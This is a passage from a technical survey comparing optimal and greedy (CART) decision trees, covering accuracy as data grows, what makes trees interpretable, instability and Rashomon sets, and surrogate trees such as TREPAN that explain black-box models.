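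Limited lookahead is attractive anyway because it is fast. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) use it for this reason in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*. They see no need to guard against searching too much, and aim for the accuracy of an optimal tree with a faster method. Cynthia Rudin and Margo Seltzer, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on GOSDT.

*Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (Schaffer, 1993) argues that every strategy against overfitting is a bias that helps on some problems and hurts on others. On this view, greedy growth is a bias toward trees whose early splits are useful on their own. It helps when the real pattern has that form and hurts when features matter only in combination. No experiment can show that one method is better for every kind of data, so the results on 109 datasets are best read as describing what usually happens on small two-class problems.

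### More data and sloping boundaries

Murthy and Salzberg suggested in 1995 that the difference between greedy and optimal trees shrinks as the amount of data grows, and Costa and Pedreira repeated the idea in a 2023 survey. The 80-case example shows why the difference might not shrink. If each case appeared a thousand times, we could be more certain that x3 has the largest gain at the root, but CART would still choose x3, and the choice would be no better.

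In simulations where the true tree had depth 3, van der Linden and colleagues found that CART with the same depth limit levelled off at 98% accuracy after about 1,000 training cases. It did not recover the true tree even with a limit of 4. Both the optimal method and CART without a limit reached 100%, but the optimal trees had eight leaves, the true number, while the CART trees had 11. When the researchers added irrelevant features, CART made more unnecessary splits and its accuracy fell, while the optimal method's accuracy did not change.

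CART also becomes less accurate when the true tree is more complicated. Murthy and Salzberg had found that greedy trees stay accurate if the number of training cases grows in proportion to the size of the true tree. Van der Linden and colleagues repeated the test with 50 training cases for each leaf of the true tree and pruned the greedy trees. CART's accuracy, with or without a depth limit, dropped sharply as the true tree got deeper, while the optimal trees' accuracy stayed close to 100%. To recover a deeper tree, CART has to make more greedy choices correctly, and it can't undo the wrong ones.

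All these simulations favour the optimal method, because the true classifier is a tree small enough for it to find. When the true boundary was a sloping line, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the optimal trees, but its trees were much larger. With equal depth limits, the optimal trees were still more accurate.

A tree that splits on one feature at a time needs many leaves to follow a diagonal boundary closely. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a case belongs to class 1 when the second feature is larger than the first. A tree can cut the first feature into m equal intervals and then split each interval once on the second feature, at the height where the diagonal crosses the interval's middle. This tree has 2m leaves and misclassifies two small triangles in each interval, which together cover 1/(4m) of the square. At depth 3 it has eight leaves and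 an error of 6.25%, and at depth 4 it has 16 leaves and an error of 3.1%. With 64 leaves the error is 0.8%. Even an optimal tree can only approximate the diagonal coarsely with eight leaves, so a greedy tree with enough leaves will eventually be more accurate.

CART without a depth limit is more accurate than optimal trees only if the data are clean enough to show where its small steps belong. When van der Linden and colleagues added noise to the features or the classes, the optimal trees became more accurate because CART's extra leaves were fitting the noise. Hyperplane splits suit a sloping boundary better than small steps do. In the 2017 tests on the balance-scale data, where the class is the side to which a scale tips, accuracy was 71.6% for OCT and 87.6% for OCT-H, which uses hyperplane splits.

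Larger trees can also predict better on real datasets. On the three large datasets they sampled, van der Linden and colleagues found that CART without a depth limit kept improving as the training data grew, and with enough data it could become more accurate than optimal trees of depth 3. On one of them, Electricity, the two were about equally accurate with 10,000 training cases, but CART's tree had more than a hundred leaves and the optimal tree had eight.

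### Accuracy at a given size

The evidence supports the claim that optimal trees are usually more accurate than greedy trees of the same size. Comparing them at a single depth tests this only roughly, because the result depends on the depth chosen. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore introduced a measure that covers a range of sizes. For each method, they train trees with one leaf, two leaves and so on up to a maximum, and average their errors on new cases. If a method produces no tree of some size, they interpolate between the errors of its nearest smaller and larger trees. If a larger tree does worse than a smaller one, they use the smaller tree's error for both, since an analyst with validation data would presumably keep the smaller tree.

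For the 80-case example, suppose new cases follow the same proportions and trees can have at most eight leaves. The best trees with one, two and three leaves have errors of 50%, 25% and 25%, and from four leaves on the error is zero. The average error over the eight sizes is 12.5%. CART's pruning sequence has trees with one, two and eight leaves, whose errors are 50%, 25% and zero. Interpolating between the last two gives an average of 17.2%. The interpolation favours CART, because it assigns errors to trees with three to seven leaves, which the pruning sequence doesn't contain.

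On the 109 datasets, with tree sizes from one to 16 leaves, optimal trees trained to minimise error did significantly better on average than CART. CART had no depth limit in this test, so it could place its leaves on a few long branches. The differences were largest for small trees. As the size limit rose, the two methods tended to approach the same accuracy, which the optimal trees reached with fewer leaves.

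In most of van der Linden and colleagues' simulations, a new case passed through about as many splits in a CART tree as in an optimal one, even when the CART tree had more leaves. CART's paths became much longer only when the training data were very noisy, for example when more than 30% of the cases had the wrong class. The smaller size of optimal trees therefore matters mainly to someone who has to read the whole tree. Someone who needs only accurate predictions may do better with a random forest than with a single tree of either kind. In the 2017 tests, the random forest was 5.4 points more accurate than OCT.

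## What makes a tree interpretable, and where the claim weakens

People mean at least three things when they call a tree interpretable. They may mean that a person can follow one of its decisions, keep the whole tree in mind, or learn something true about the data from it. A tree can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) compares following a tree's decision to human thought, because each question depends on the earlier answers. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) considers how people read a whole tree, split by split from the root, and treats the number of splits as one measure of how hard this is. Bertsimas and his coauthors' main evidence that people can learn about the data from a tree is the 2017 simulations, where OCT's trees were closer than CART's to the trees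 that had generated the cases.

Breiman, who helped invent CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability. Bertsimas and Digalakis quote the grade, but they think a tree can't provide trustworthy knowledge about the problem if it changes greatly when the data change slightly, as some trees do.

### Following one decision

The POTTER calculator (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) uses optimal classification trees to estimate a patient's risk of death and complications after an emergency operation. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 patients, according to *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*. Surgeons can use it at the bedside as a phone app, and *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains that each answer determines the next question. *Validation of the emergency surgery score (ESS) in a UK patient population*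 reports that the app needs 4 to 11 answers to predict death.

A surgeon can retrace 11 answers, so POTTER supports the claim that a person can follow a decision. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* nevertheless criticises it as hard to grasp, citing hundreds of input variables, hundreds of splits and depths in the dozens. These figures seem to conflict with a maximum of 11 questions. This may be partly because POTTER also predicts 18 specific complications, some of which may need larger trees. Several splits on a path can also test the same answer, such as the patient's age, against different thresholds, so a path can have more splits than questions.

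The criticism is also about the whole tree, while the number of questions measures only one path through it. An app that asks one question at a time takes the surgeon down a single path without showing the others. Even if every question were a single split, a tree with 11 splits on its longest path could have up to 2,048 leaves.

### Conditions that a decision doesn't need

Someone who follows a path through a tree may still not know which of its conditions mattered. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) look for conditions that could be dropped from a path without changing the class. Even the small heart-attack tree from the first section has two such conditions.

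| Path | Class | Conditions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 91 or lower | High risk | Blood pressure 91 or lower |
| Blood pressure above 91, age 62.5 or under | Low risk | Both |
| Blood pressure above 91, age over 62.5, no tachycardia | Low risk | Blood pressure above 91, no tachycardia |
| Blood pressure above 91, age over 62.5, tachycardia | High risk | Age over 62.5, tachycardia |

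In the last row, blood pressure makes no difference to the classification, because the tree would also classify the patient as high-risk, at the first split, if it were 91 or lower. A doctor who reads only this path might think that a blood pressure above 91 contributed to the high risk, when it is the favourable result.

To find such conditions, Izza and colleagues remove one feature from the path at a time and check whether a patient who meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf with a different class. If so, they put the feature back. In trees of depth up to 6 built with Interpretable AI, software based on the work of Bertsimas and Dunn, an average of 32.1% of the paths contained an unneeded feature. For an older tree-growing program, ITI, the figure was 46.9%, but its trees were deeper on average, so the difference may not come from how the two programs choose splits. Among optimal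 trees published in other papers, 55% to 75% of the paths had unneeded features, including one path that tested five features when two were enough.

Better training can't always prevent this. Suppose a patient belongs to class 1 if any of ten symptoms is present. Whatever order a tree tests them in, one path has nine absent symptoms followed by a present one, and only the last condition is needed to put the patient in class 1. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that classifies all such patients correctly, including the smallest, has a path like this.

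"On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees" concludes that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This seems too strong, because a path with an unneeded condition still gives a correct reason for the decision, and a program can remove the condition. For the Interpretable AI trees, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. But a reader can't do it by looking at the path alone, because whether a condition is needed depends on the other branches, so a surgeon who has answered 11 questions can't tell from the answers which of them affected the result.

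### The number of splits and their order

The number of splits is a crude measure of how easy a tree is to read. *The Price of Interpretability* illustrates this with two trees that sort 50 irises into two species. Both have depth 2, three splits and two errors. In one, the first split separates the species fairly well. In the other, the first split leaves many errors, and the tree makes sense only after the reader has seen the later splits.

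To distinguish such trees, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues imagine a reader who takes in one split at a time. If c_k is the number of errors the partial tree makes after k splits, a tree with K splits has the interpretability loss

γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γ^K c_K

where γ is a positive number and a lower loss means a more interpretable tree. If the reader could take in the splits in several orders, the order with the lowest loss counts. When γ is very large, the tree with the fewest splits always wins. When γ is close to zero, only the first few splits matter, and the measure favours trees that a greedy method would build.

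The 80-case example shows how much depends on γ. The optimal tree splits on x1 and then x2, while the greedy tree splits on x3 and then on both of the others. Neither tree makes any errors once complete.

| Splits read | Errors of the optimal tree | Errors of the greedy tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | | 10 |
| 5 | | 10 |
| 6 | | 5 |
| 7 | | 0 |

With γ = 1, the loss is 60 for the optimal tree and 80 for the greedy one. With γ = ½, it is 25 for the optimal tree and about 18 for the greedy one, so the greedy tree counts as more interpretable despite its eight leaves and useless root split. The ranking changes at a γ of about 0.79. Preferring the greedy tree is reasonable for someone who will read only the top of the tree, since x3 is the best single feature. But the data can't determine the right γ, and the measure covers only how easily a person can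 take in the tree, not whether the tree describes the data accurately.

### Experiments with readers

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested how well people read trees. Their 69 participants were data-mining experts, students and other computer specialists. Fifty-two answered all 98 questions, and the rest answered only the questions on classifying a case. The 11 trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, a subject chosen because it is familiar.

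| Task | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features must change, or stay the same, for the animal to get another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Participants could nearly always follow one decision. The last task was harder because they had to scan the whole tree. Experts got 89% right and students got 64%. The surgeons who might use a tree like POTTER's are not necessarily experts in reading trees.

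The best measure of difficulty depended on the task. For a question about one case, the depth of the leaf the participant had to reach mattered most. When participants rated whole trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth. This supports penalizing each split, as OCT does, over limiting depth alone. But the correlations come from only 11 trees, none with more than 11 leaves, so they are weak evidence about a full tree of depth 5, which has 32 leaves.

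Presentation also affected how easy a tree was to understand. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant that the two were equally easy to understand. On average, they favored 4 leaves over 10 by 1.92 points, meaningful feature and class names over meaningless ones by 1.54, and a diagram over plain text by 2.31. Each figure comes from a single comparison, but together they suggest that poor presentation can cancel much of the benefit of a small tree.

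Piltaver and colleagues trained these trees with Orange, a data-mining program, or built them by hand, so none came from an optimal method. The findings on size should also apply to optimal trees, because readers see only the finished tree. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information, and the splits that settle the most common cases, near the top. An optimal tree may not have this order, because OCT's objective penalizes every split equally, wherever it is in the tree.

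A tree may not be the easiest format, either. Piltaver and colleagues describe an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) in which business students with no experience with any of the formats did better with decision tables than with trees or written rules.

Researchers can also measure how well people understand trees and use the results to choose among them. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people learned to use trees to identify suspected cases of cancer. How well they understood a tree correlated with its characteristics, so the researchers trained a model to predict understanding and help choose the most suitable tree. In further experiments on Crohn's disease, people understood the trees better and classified cases more accurately.

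### Splits on sums of many features

OCT-H trees are often shallower than ordinary trees, but each split can use many more features. A full depth-2 OCT-H tree with ten features per split has only 3 splits but 30 feature terms to read, twice as many as a full depth-4 tree with one feature per split.

| | One feature per split | Ten features per split |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 | 2 |
| Splits | 15 | 3 |
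| Leaves | 16 | 4 |
| Numbers in the tree | 15 thresholds | 30 weights and 3 thresholds |
| Work to classify one case | 4 comparisons | 20 multiplications, 18 additions and 2 comparisons |
| OCT-H's penalty for size | 15α | 30α |

The OCT-H tree is simpler than the ordinary tree when measured by depth, splits or leaves, but twice as complex when measured by the penalty Bertsimas and Dunn chose, which counts the features in each split. A doctor could use the ordinary tree from memory after some practice, but would need a calculator for the OCT-H tree.

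A split on a single measurement, such as "blood pressure is 91 or lower", gives a reason that a doctor can check and dispute. If the split instead tests whether a weighted sum of ten measurements falls below a threshold, no single measurement is the reason, since a change in any of the others could have offset it. The sign of a weight shows which way a feature pushes the sum, but when a path has two such splits, the same feature may push in opposite directions.

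Sums of a few features can be easier to read than separate thresholds. In the earlier example with a diagonal boundary, a single OCT-H split replaces a staircase of thresholds. For the 80 cases, the two sums in the OCT-H tree count how many of x1 and x2 are 1. A case belongs to class 1 if exactly one of them is, which is how most people would describe the pattern. An OCT-H tree is therefore easier to read if the analyst limits the number of features per split as well as the depth.

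### What a split reveals about the data

The greedy tree for the 80 cases makes x3 look decisive, although the optimal tree doesn't use it. Removing unneeded conditions from the greedy tree's eight paths corrects this impression, because x3 drops out of all of them and the paths that remain are those of the optimal tree.

The optimal tree can mislead in the opposite way by leaving out x3. That feature matches the class in 60 of the 80 cases, but a reader might conclude from the tree that it has nothing to do with the class. If x1 were too expensive to measure, x3 would be the most useful feature left. A feature's absence from an optimal tree means only that the tree doesn't need it when the other features are available.

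A split also shows only that a feature helps predict the outcome, not that it causes it. In the heart-attack tree, a fast heartbeat puts some older patients in the high-risk leaf, but it may be a sign of a damaged heart, and slowing the heartbeat with a drug might not make the patient safer. It is especially tempting to read a split as causal when one of the features is a treatment, as in a dataset Bertsimas and Digalakis use, which concerns whether radiotherapy reduces the risk that a sarcoma (a type of tumour) returns.

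Suppose 100 patients have severe tumours and 100 have mild ones, and doctors give radiotherapy to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Among severe cases, the tumour returns in 40% of treated patients and 60% of untreated ones. Among mild cases, the figures are 5% and 10%. Radiotherapy is associated with fewer recurrences in both groups, but overall the tumour returns in 33 of the 100 treated patients and only 20 of the 100 untreated ones. If severity isn't among the features, a tree that splits on radiotherapy will show a higher risk for treated patients. Proving that the tree is optimal doesn't prevent this, because the proof covers only the tree's errors and size.

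### Small changes in the data

Changing a single record can change the optimal tree completely. For the 80 cases with α = 0.24, the tree with three splits is optimal because its objective value is 3 × 0.24 = 0.72, while the single split on x3 has a value of 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74. If one of the 20 cases that x3 misclassifies was recorded with the wrong class, correcting it lowers the baseline to 39 errors. The tree with three splits now makes one error, for a value of about 0.746, and the single split makes 19, for a value of about 0.727. The optimal tree now splits only on x3 instead of on x1 and x2, and each tree could be certified as optimal for its own version of the data.

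Bertsimas and Digalakis show the same problem on real data. They trained one CART tree on half of the training data for sarcoma patients and another on all of it, choosing the settings for each by cross-validation. The first tree had depth 4 and used five features, while the second had depth 2 and used two. A doctor who had learned to trust the first tree would have good reason to question the second.

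To measure such changes, they treat each path as a box in the space of cases, together with a class. The distance between two paths is

the sum over features of (difference in upper limits + difference in lower limits) ÷ (2 × the feature's range) + λ if the classes differ

where λ sets how much a difference in class counts. (Features with categories have a similar term.) A program then pairs the paths of one tree with those of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, and adds a charge for any path left over. The order of the splits doesn't matter. The two optimal trees for the 80 cases, which test x1 and x2 in opposite orders, have a distance of zero. The two sarcoma trees were 11.2% of the maximum possible distance apart. This is a large difference, because even trees whose thresholds had moved by an average of half the feature's range were only about 12.5% apart.

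Their method for finding a more stable tree has four steps:

1. Train many trees on random resamples of the first part of the data, with various depths and minimum leaf sizes.
2. Train many more in the same way on all the training data.
3. For each tree in the second group, calculate its average distance from the first group and its accuracy on held-out data.
4. Discard every tree that another tree matches or beats on both measures, with a clear win on at least one.

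An average of five trees remained for the analyst to choose from. On the sarcoma data, the trees chosen this way before and after the new data arrived used the same features and were only 0.18% apart.

Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable of the remaining trees instead of the most accurate reduced the average distance by 38% and lowered AUC by 4.6%, from 0.80 to 0.76. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't.) The method selected both of these trees, so the figures don't compare a stable tree with an ordinary one. On three of the six datasets, the most stable tree had a higher mean AUC than a CART tree tuned by cross-validation. Bertsimas and Digalakis also appear to have chosen the most accurate tree using the same held-out data they scored it on. If so, its AUC is probably too high, and choosing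 the most stable tree lowers AUC by less than 4.6%.

The stable trees were also smaller, averaging 44 nodes (splits and leaves) instead of 56, so stability and readability did not conflict. However, the experiment used only CART trees, so it did not test optimal trees. Bertsimas and Digalakis state, citing earlier work, that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable.

### All the good trees

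When many trees are almost equally good, a small change in the data can change which one is best, so the chosen tree is unstable. Breiman called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective value is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible value, where ε is a margin such as 0.1.

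*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole set for small trees. TreeFARMS searches in the same way as GOSDT, but discards a partial tree only if the lower bound shows that it can't come within the margin. On Monk2, a small test dataset, it took 46 seconds to find about 10⁸ trees within 10% of the best. On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, there were about 10¹² within 15%. Training trees on random subsets of the data found only a tiny fraction of the set.

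These counts overstate the variety. Two trees that test the same features in a different order count separately, even if they classify every case identically. Trees with useless extra splits also count separately, as long as the added penalty stays within the margin. The COMPAS run used a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, so if the best objective value were 0.35, a 15% margin would allow ten extra leaves that correct no errors.

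*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster program, SORTD, which lists the trees from best to worst. For each root split, it keeps sorted lists of subtrees for the left and right groups. Suppose the two best left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees score 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The best tree combines the first of each, for a total of 0.20. The next tree must replace either the left subtree (0.50) or the right one (0.42), so the program lists the 0.42 tree and keeps the other for later. It needs to calculate a subtree only when the list reaches it, and an analyst can stop after any number of trees.

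SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS on 30 datasets. At depth 5, it usually took less than ten seconds, even for sets of up to a million trees. Like STreeD, both programs accept only yes-or-no features.

With so many good trees, drawing conclusions from just one seems hard to justify. Xin and colleagues argue that the whole set is more informative than any single tree. They calculate how much each good tree relies on each feature and report the range. On survey data about who would accept a coupon for a bar, the two features describing how often people went to bars were the most important in all the good trees. This is much stronger evidence that they matter than finding them in the best tree alone. On COMPAS, features based on prior offences were very important in some of the good trees, which is a weaker finding.

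For the 80 cases with α = 0.1, the best objective value is 0.3, and only two trees are within 10% of it. They test x1 and x2 in opposite orders, and neither uses x3. So any small, accurate tree for these cases needs x1 and x2 but not x3. Neither the greedy tree nor the optimal tree alone could justify this conclusion.

The full set also makes instability less worrying. In one test, Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the cases from a dataset. The best tree could change, but trees that had been good on all the data usually remained good. They also prove that if k of n cases are removed, the new best tree is certain to be in the original set when

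ε ≥ 2k ÷ (n × the lowest objective value)

where the objective is the error rate plus a charge per leaf. If the lowest value is 0.2 and 1% of the cases are removed, a margin of 10% is enough. An analyst with the complete list would therefore already have the tree that replaces the best one.

A much shorter list of trees may be enough to judge which features matter. Arslan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much the objective values rise when the program can't use it. They compared feature rankings based on the best 10,000 trees with rankings based on fewer, using 20 random resamples of each of 29 datasets. They measured the overlap between two rankings' top five features as the number in both top fives divided by the number in either. This overlap was at least 0.8 on 19 datasets with only the best tree and on 26 with the best 100. Rankings of all the features agreed less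 well. Their rank correlation with the 10,000-tree ranking was at least 0.7 on 5 datasets with only the best tree and on 17 with the best 100.

People can't read a million trees, so they rely on summaries like these or pick one tree from the set. Xin and colleagues see the choice as an advantage, because users can favour trees that are fairer, easier to apply or more consistent with what they know about causes. Arslan and colleagues, for example, searched the ten million most accurate trees for ones that treat two groups of people more equally. But someone who picks a tree because it agrees with their beliefs can't cite its splits as evidence for those beliefs. The same caution applies to a tree that explains another model, since another tree with different splits may match that model's predictions equally well.

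## Training a tree to reproduce another model's decisions

A surrogate tree explains another model, called the black-box model. It is an ordinary classification tree trained to predict the black-box model's outputs instead of the true classes. To get the training labels, the analyst runs the black-box model on a set of cases and records the class it assigns to each. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same class as the black-box model, while its accuracy is the share on which it gives the true class. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists both as desirable, but one can be high when the other is low.

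A good surrogate tree copies the model's mistakes, so it can differ from the tree that best predicts the true classes. For example, a poor model for the 80 cases of the earlier sections might predict class 1 whenever x3 is 1. A surrogate tree needs only one split, on x3, to reach a fidelity of 100%, and its accuracy is 75%. The optimal tree for the true classes, which splits on x1 and x2, has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 75%. This tree is better for classifying new cases, but the split on x3 shows how the model decides.

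Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish fitting a surrogate to a black-box model from directly training a model that people can read. A readable model can replace the black box. With a surrogate tree, as described by Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) in *Concept Tree*, the black box still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them.

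### One tree for all cases, or one for each

A global surrogate imitates the black-box model on all cases, while a local surrogate imitates it only on cases similar to the one being explained, such as a particular rejected loan application. The most popular local method is LIME. To explain a decision about a photo, LIME divides the photo into patches, makes many variations by blanking out some of them, and runs the black-box model on each variation (Sokol and Flach, 2020). It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to the outputs, counting variations close to the original more heavily. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach replace the weighted sum with a small tree. A photo with 11 patches has only 2,048 variations, so a large enough tree can match the black-box model on all of them.

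*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) explains that surrogates are fitted locally because a simple model that can't follow the black box everywhere may follow it closely in a small region. Working locally helps a linear model more than it helps a tree with one feature per split. In a small region, a smoothly curved boundary is nearly a straight line, which a linear model can match. A tree must still approximate a sloping line with a staircase, however small the region is.

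### From inputs to a finished tree

Training a global surrogate takes six steps:

1. Choose features that the reader will understand. They need not be the ones the black-box model uses.
2. Collect real cases, or generate artificial ones, with values for both sets of features.
3. Run the black-box model on every case and record the class it assigns.
4. Set some real cases aside and train trees of several sizes on the rest.
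5. Choose the size by cross-validation, as for any other tree, but score each tree on fidelity.
6. Report the chosen tree's fidelity on the cases set aside.

The first step matters most when many features measure nearly the same thing. Renard and colleagues studied a random forest that used 134 monthly indicators of the US economy to predict whether unemployment would fall. An ordinary surrogate tree picks one indicator from a group of similar ones more or less arbitrarily, and a reader may conclude that the others don't matter. Renard and colleagues therefore grouped the indicators by subject (such as housing or the labour market) or by correlation, and let each split use only one group. Cross-validated fidelity ranged from 65% to 76% over nine versions, with and without groups, but varied so much between folds that no version was clearly best. Even the most faithful tree disagreed with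 the forest on about a quarter of the months, so an economist would have to be careful about reading any of the trees as a description of the forest.

Generated inputs are easy to produce, but they can be impossible. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical features of real records from a US census dataset. About 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, usually because they had a negative capital gain or loss. Both values are zero for most people, so noise makes each one negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three-quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Resampling real records near the case in question produced no violations.

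Generated inputs can also be individually possible but occur in the wrong proportions. Suppose a better black-box model for the 80 cases predicts the class correctly from x1 and x2. On cases like the original 80, a single split on x3 has a fidelity of 75%, because x3 usually matches the class. If the analyst instead generates cases by drawing each feature independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely, as they are in the data, all eight combinations become equally common. x3 is then unrelated to the class, and the same split's fidelity falls to 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure fidelity on different sets of inputs, so analysts should report which set they used.

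The final check can usually use more real cases than an accuracy test, because measuring fidelity doesn't require the true classes. A hospital may know the outcomes of only 500 patients but have records for thousands more, and the black-box model can label all of them.

### TREPAN and active sampling

Learning a tree by querying another model goes back to the 1990s, when the black boxes were small neural networks. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, a program that uses the network as an oracle, which means that it can obtain the network's output for any case.

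In ordinary tree growing, splits far down the tree depend on the few training cases that reach them. To address this, TREPAN generates extra cases before choosing a split, until it has at least 1,000 at that node. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path from the root, and uses the network to assign the class.

The program also chooses which leaf to split next. It gives each leaf the score

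(share of cases that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

and splits the leaf with the highest score. A leaf that receives 40% of cases with a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04, while one that receives 10% with a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05 and goes first. TREPAN stops when the leaves are almost certainly pure or the tree reaches a set size, which was 15 splits in these tests. Each split can require that at least m of n conditions hold, such as two out of three symptoms, so it may take longer to read than a split on one feature.

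Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a greedy program similar to CART that learned from the true classes.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sequences that start gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
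| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four datasets, the tree trained on the network's answers predicted the true classes better than the tree trained on the true classes, and the difference was significant on all but the promoter dataset. TREPAN's more flexible splits do not fully explain this, because another program that used the same kind of splits but trained on the true classes also did worse than TREPAN. However, the datasets were favourable. In the thesis that followed, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) explains that the tests used problems on which networks beat ordinary trees, since there is otherwise little reason to extract a tree from a network.

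Craven's thesis also describes an early form of the fifth and sixth steps above. TREPAN grew each tree one split at a time, up to 31 splits, and kept the version with the highest fidelity on a held-out tenth of the training data. Craven then measured fidelity on separate test cases. He used real cases so that each kind would count as often as it occurs.

To test whether the generated cases helped, Craven ran TREPAN without them on six datasets. Fidelity was clearly lower on three and about the same on two, one of which had 20,000 real cases, so extra ones added little. On the sixth, about telephone line faults, TREPAN did considerably better without the generated cases. That dataset's features depend on each other in known ways, and drawing them separately produced combinations that reduced TREPAN's fidelity. Drawing every value with equal probability, regardless of the training data, gave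 worse results on three of the six datasets, including this one.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani first fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data, which can capture some of the dependence between features. At each node of the tree, their program samples new cases from this distribution that would reach the node, labels them with the black-box model and chooses a split. In tests on a random forest for diabetes risk and a controller that balances a pole on a cart, their trees matched the black-box model better than trees from several earlier methods.

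They also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the tree approaches the one that greedy growth would produce with unlimited data. This guarantee is useful against overfitting, but a greedy tree can still miss a pattern like XOR, however many labeled samples it is trained on.

### Why fit an optimal tree

To train an optimal surrogate, the analyst gives the solver the black-box model's outputs in place of the true classes. In OCT the objective becomes

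(disagreements ÷ baseline) + α × (number of splits)

where the baseline is now the number of cases outside the black-box model's most common class. All the constraints stay the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that existing solvers for optimal trees "could be directly reused" in this way. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) formulates a similar mixed-integer problem for imitating a forest with a single tree whose splits use several features.

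One reason to use an optimal tree as the surrogate is that, with a limit on the number of leaves and no other penalty, it agrees with the black-box model on as many training cases as any tree of that size can. If its training fidelity, the share of training cases on which the two agree, is only 80%, the cause is the size limit or the available features, and a better algorithm would not help. If a greedy surrogate has a fidelity of 80%, the black-box model may be too complicated for a small tree, or the algorithm may have missed a better tree. The same uncertainty remains when an optimal search stops at its time limit.

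Another argument is that the labels contain no random noise. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, but a deterministic model always assigns them the same class. This is also a deduction, and it can fail if the tree uses fewer features than the black-box model. Two cases can then have the same values for the tree's features but different labels, which has the same effect as noise.

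On clean data, large greedy trees followed a sloping boundary better than small optimal ones, so clean labels do not favour optimal trees in general. The case for an optimal surrogate depends on the need for a small tree. If a tree with several hundred leaves were acceptable, CART with plenty of generated labels might be as faithful and much faster.

The supply of labels is the most distinctive advantage of a surrogate, because it can make training fidelity a reliable guide to fidelity on new cases. Suppose there are 50 yes-or-no features and a depth limit of 3. The number of possible trees, M, is at most 50⁷ × 2⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that with

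n = ln(2M ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.02²)

randomly drawn cases, there is at least a 95% chance that every one of these trees has a training fidelity within two percentage points of its fidelity on new cases from the same source. This comes to about 46,000 cases. The best tree on the training cases is then at most four points less faithful on new ones than the best depth-3 tree there is. With 215 cases, the number of patients in the heart-attack study, the same formula gives a margin of 29 points instead of two. (Real margins are usually much smaller, because the formula allows for the worst case.) A black-box model can often label 46,000 cases quickly, and the running time of dynamic programming grows only in proportion to the number of cases. But the guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the training cases, and Craven's telephone data show what can happen when the generated cases are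 unlike the real ones.

Koch, Strassle and Tan proved that learning trees is NP-hard even for programs that can query the label of any case, so having a model to supply labels doesn't make the search easy. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) avoids this obstacle for neural networks with an algorithm that also uses the network's internal calculations, assuming that these encode the tree's steps in a simple way. A solver that uses only the model's outputs must rely on the tree being small.

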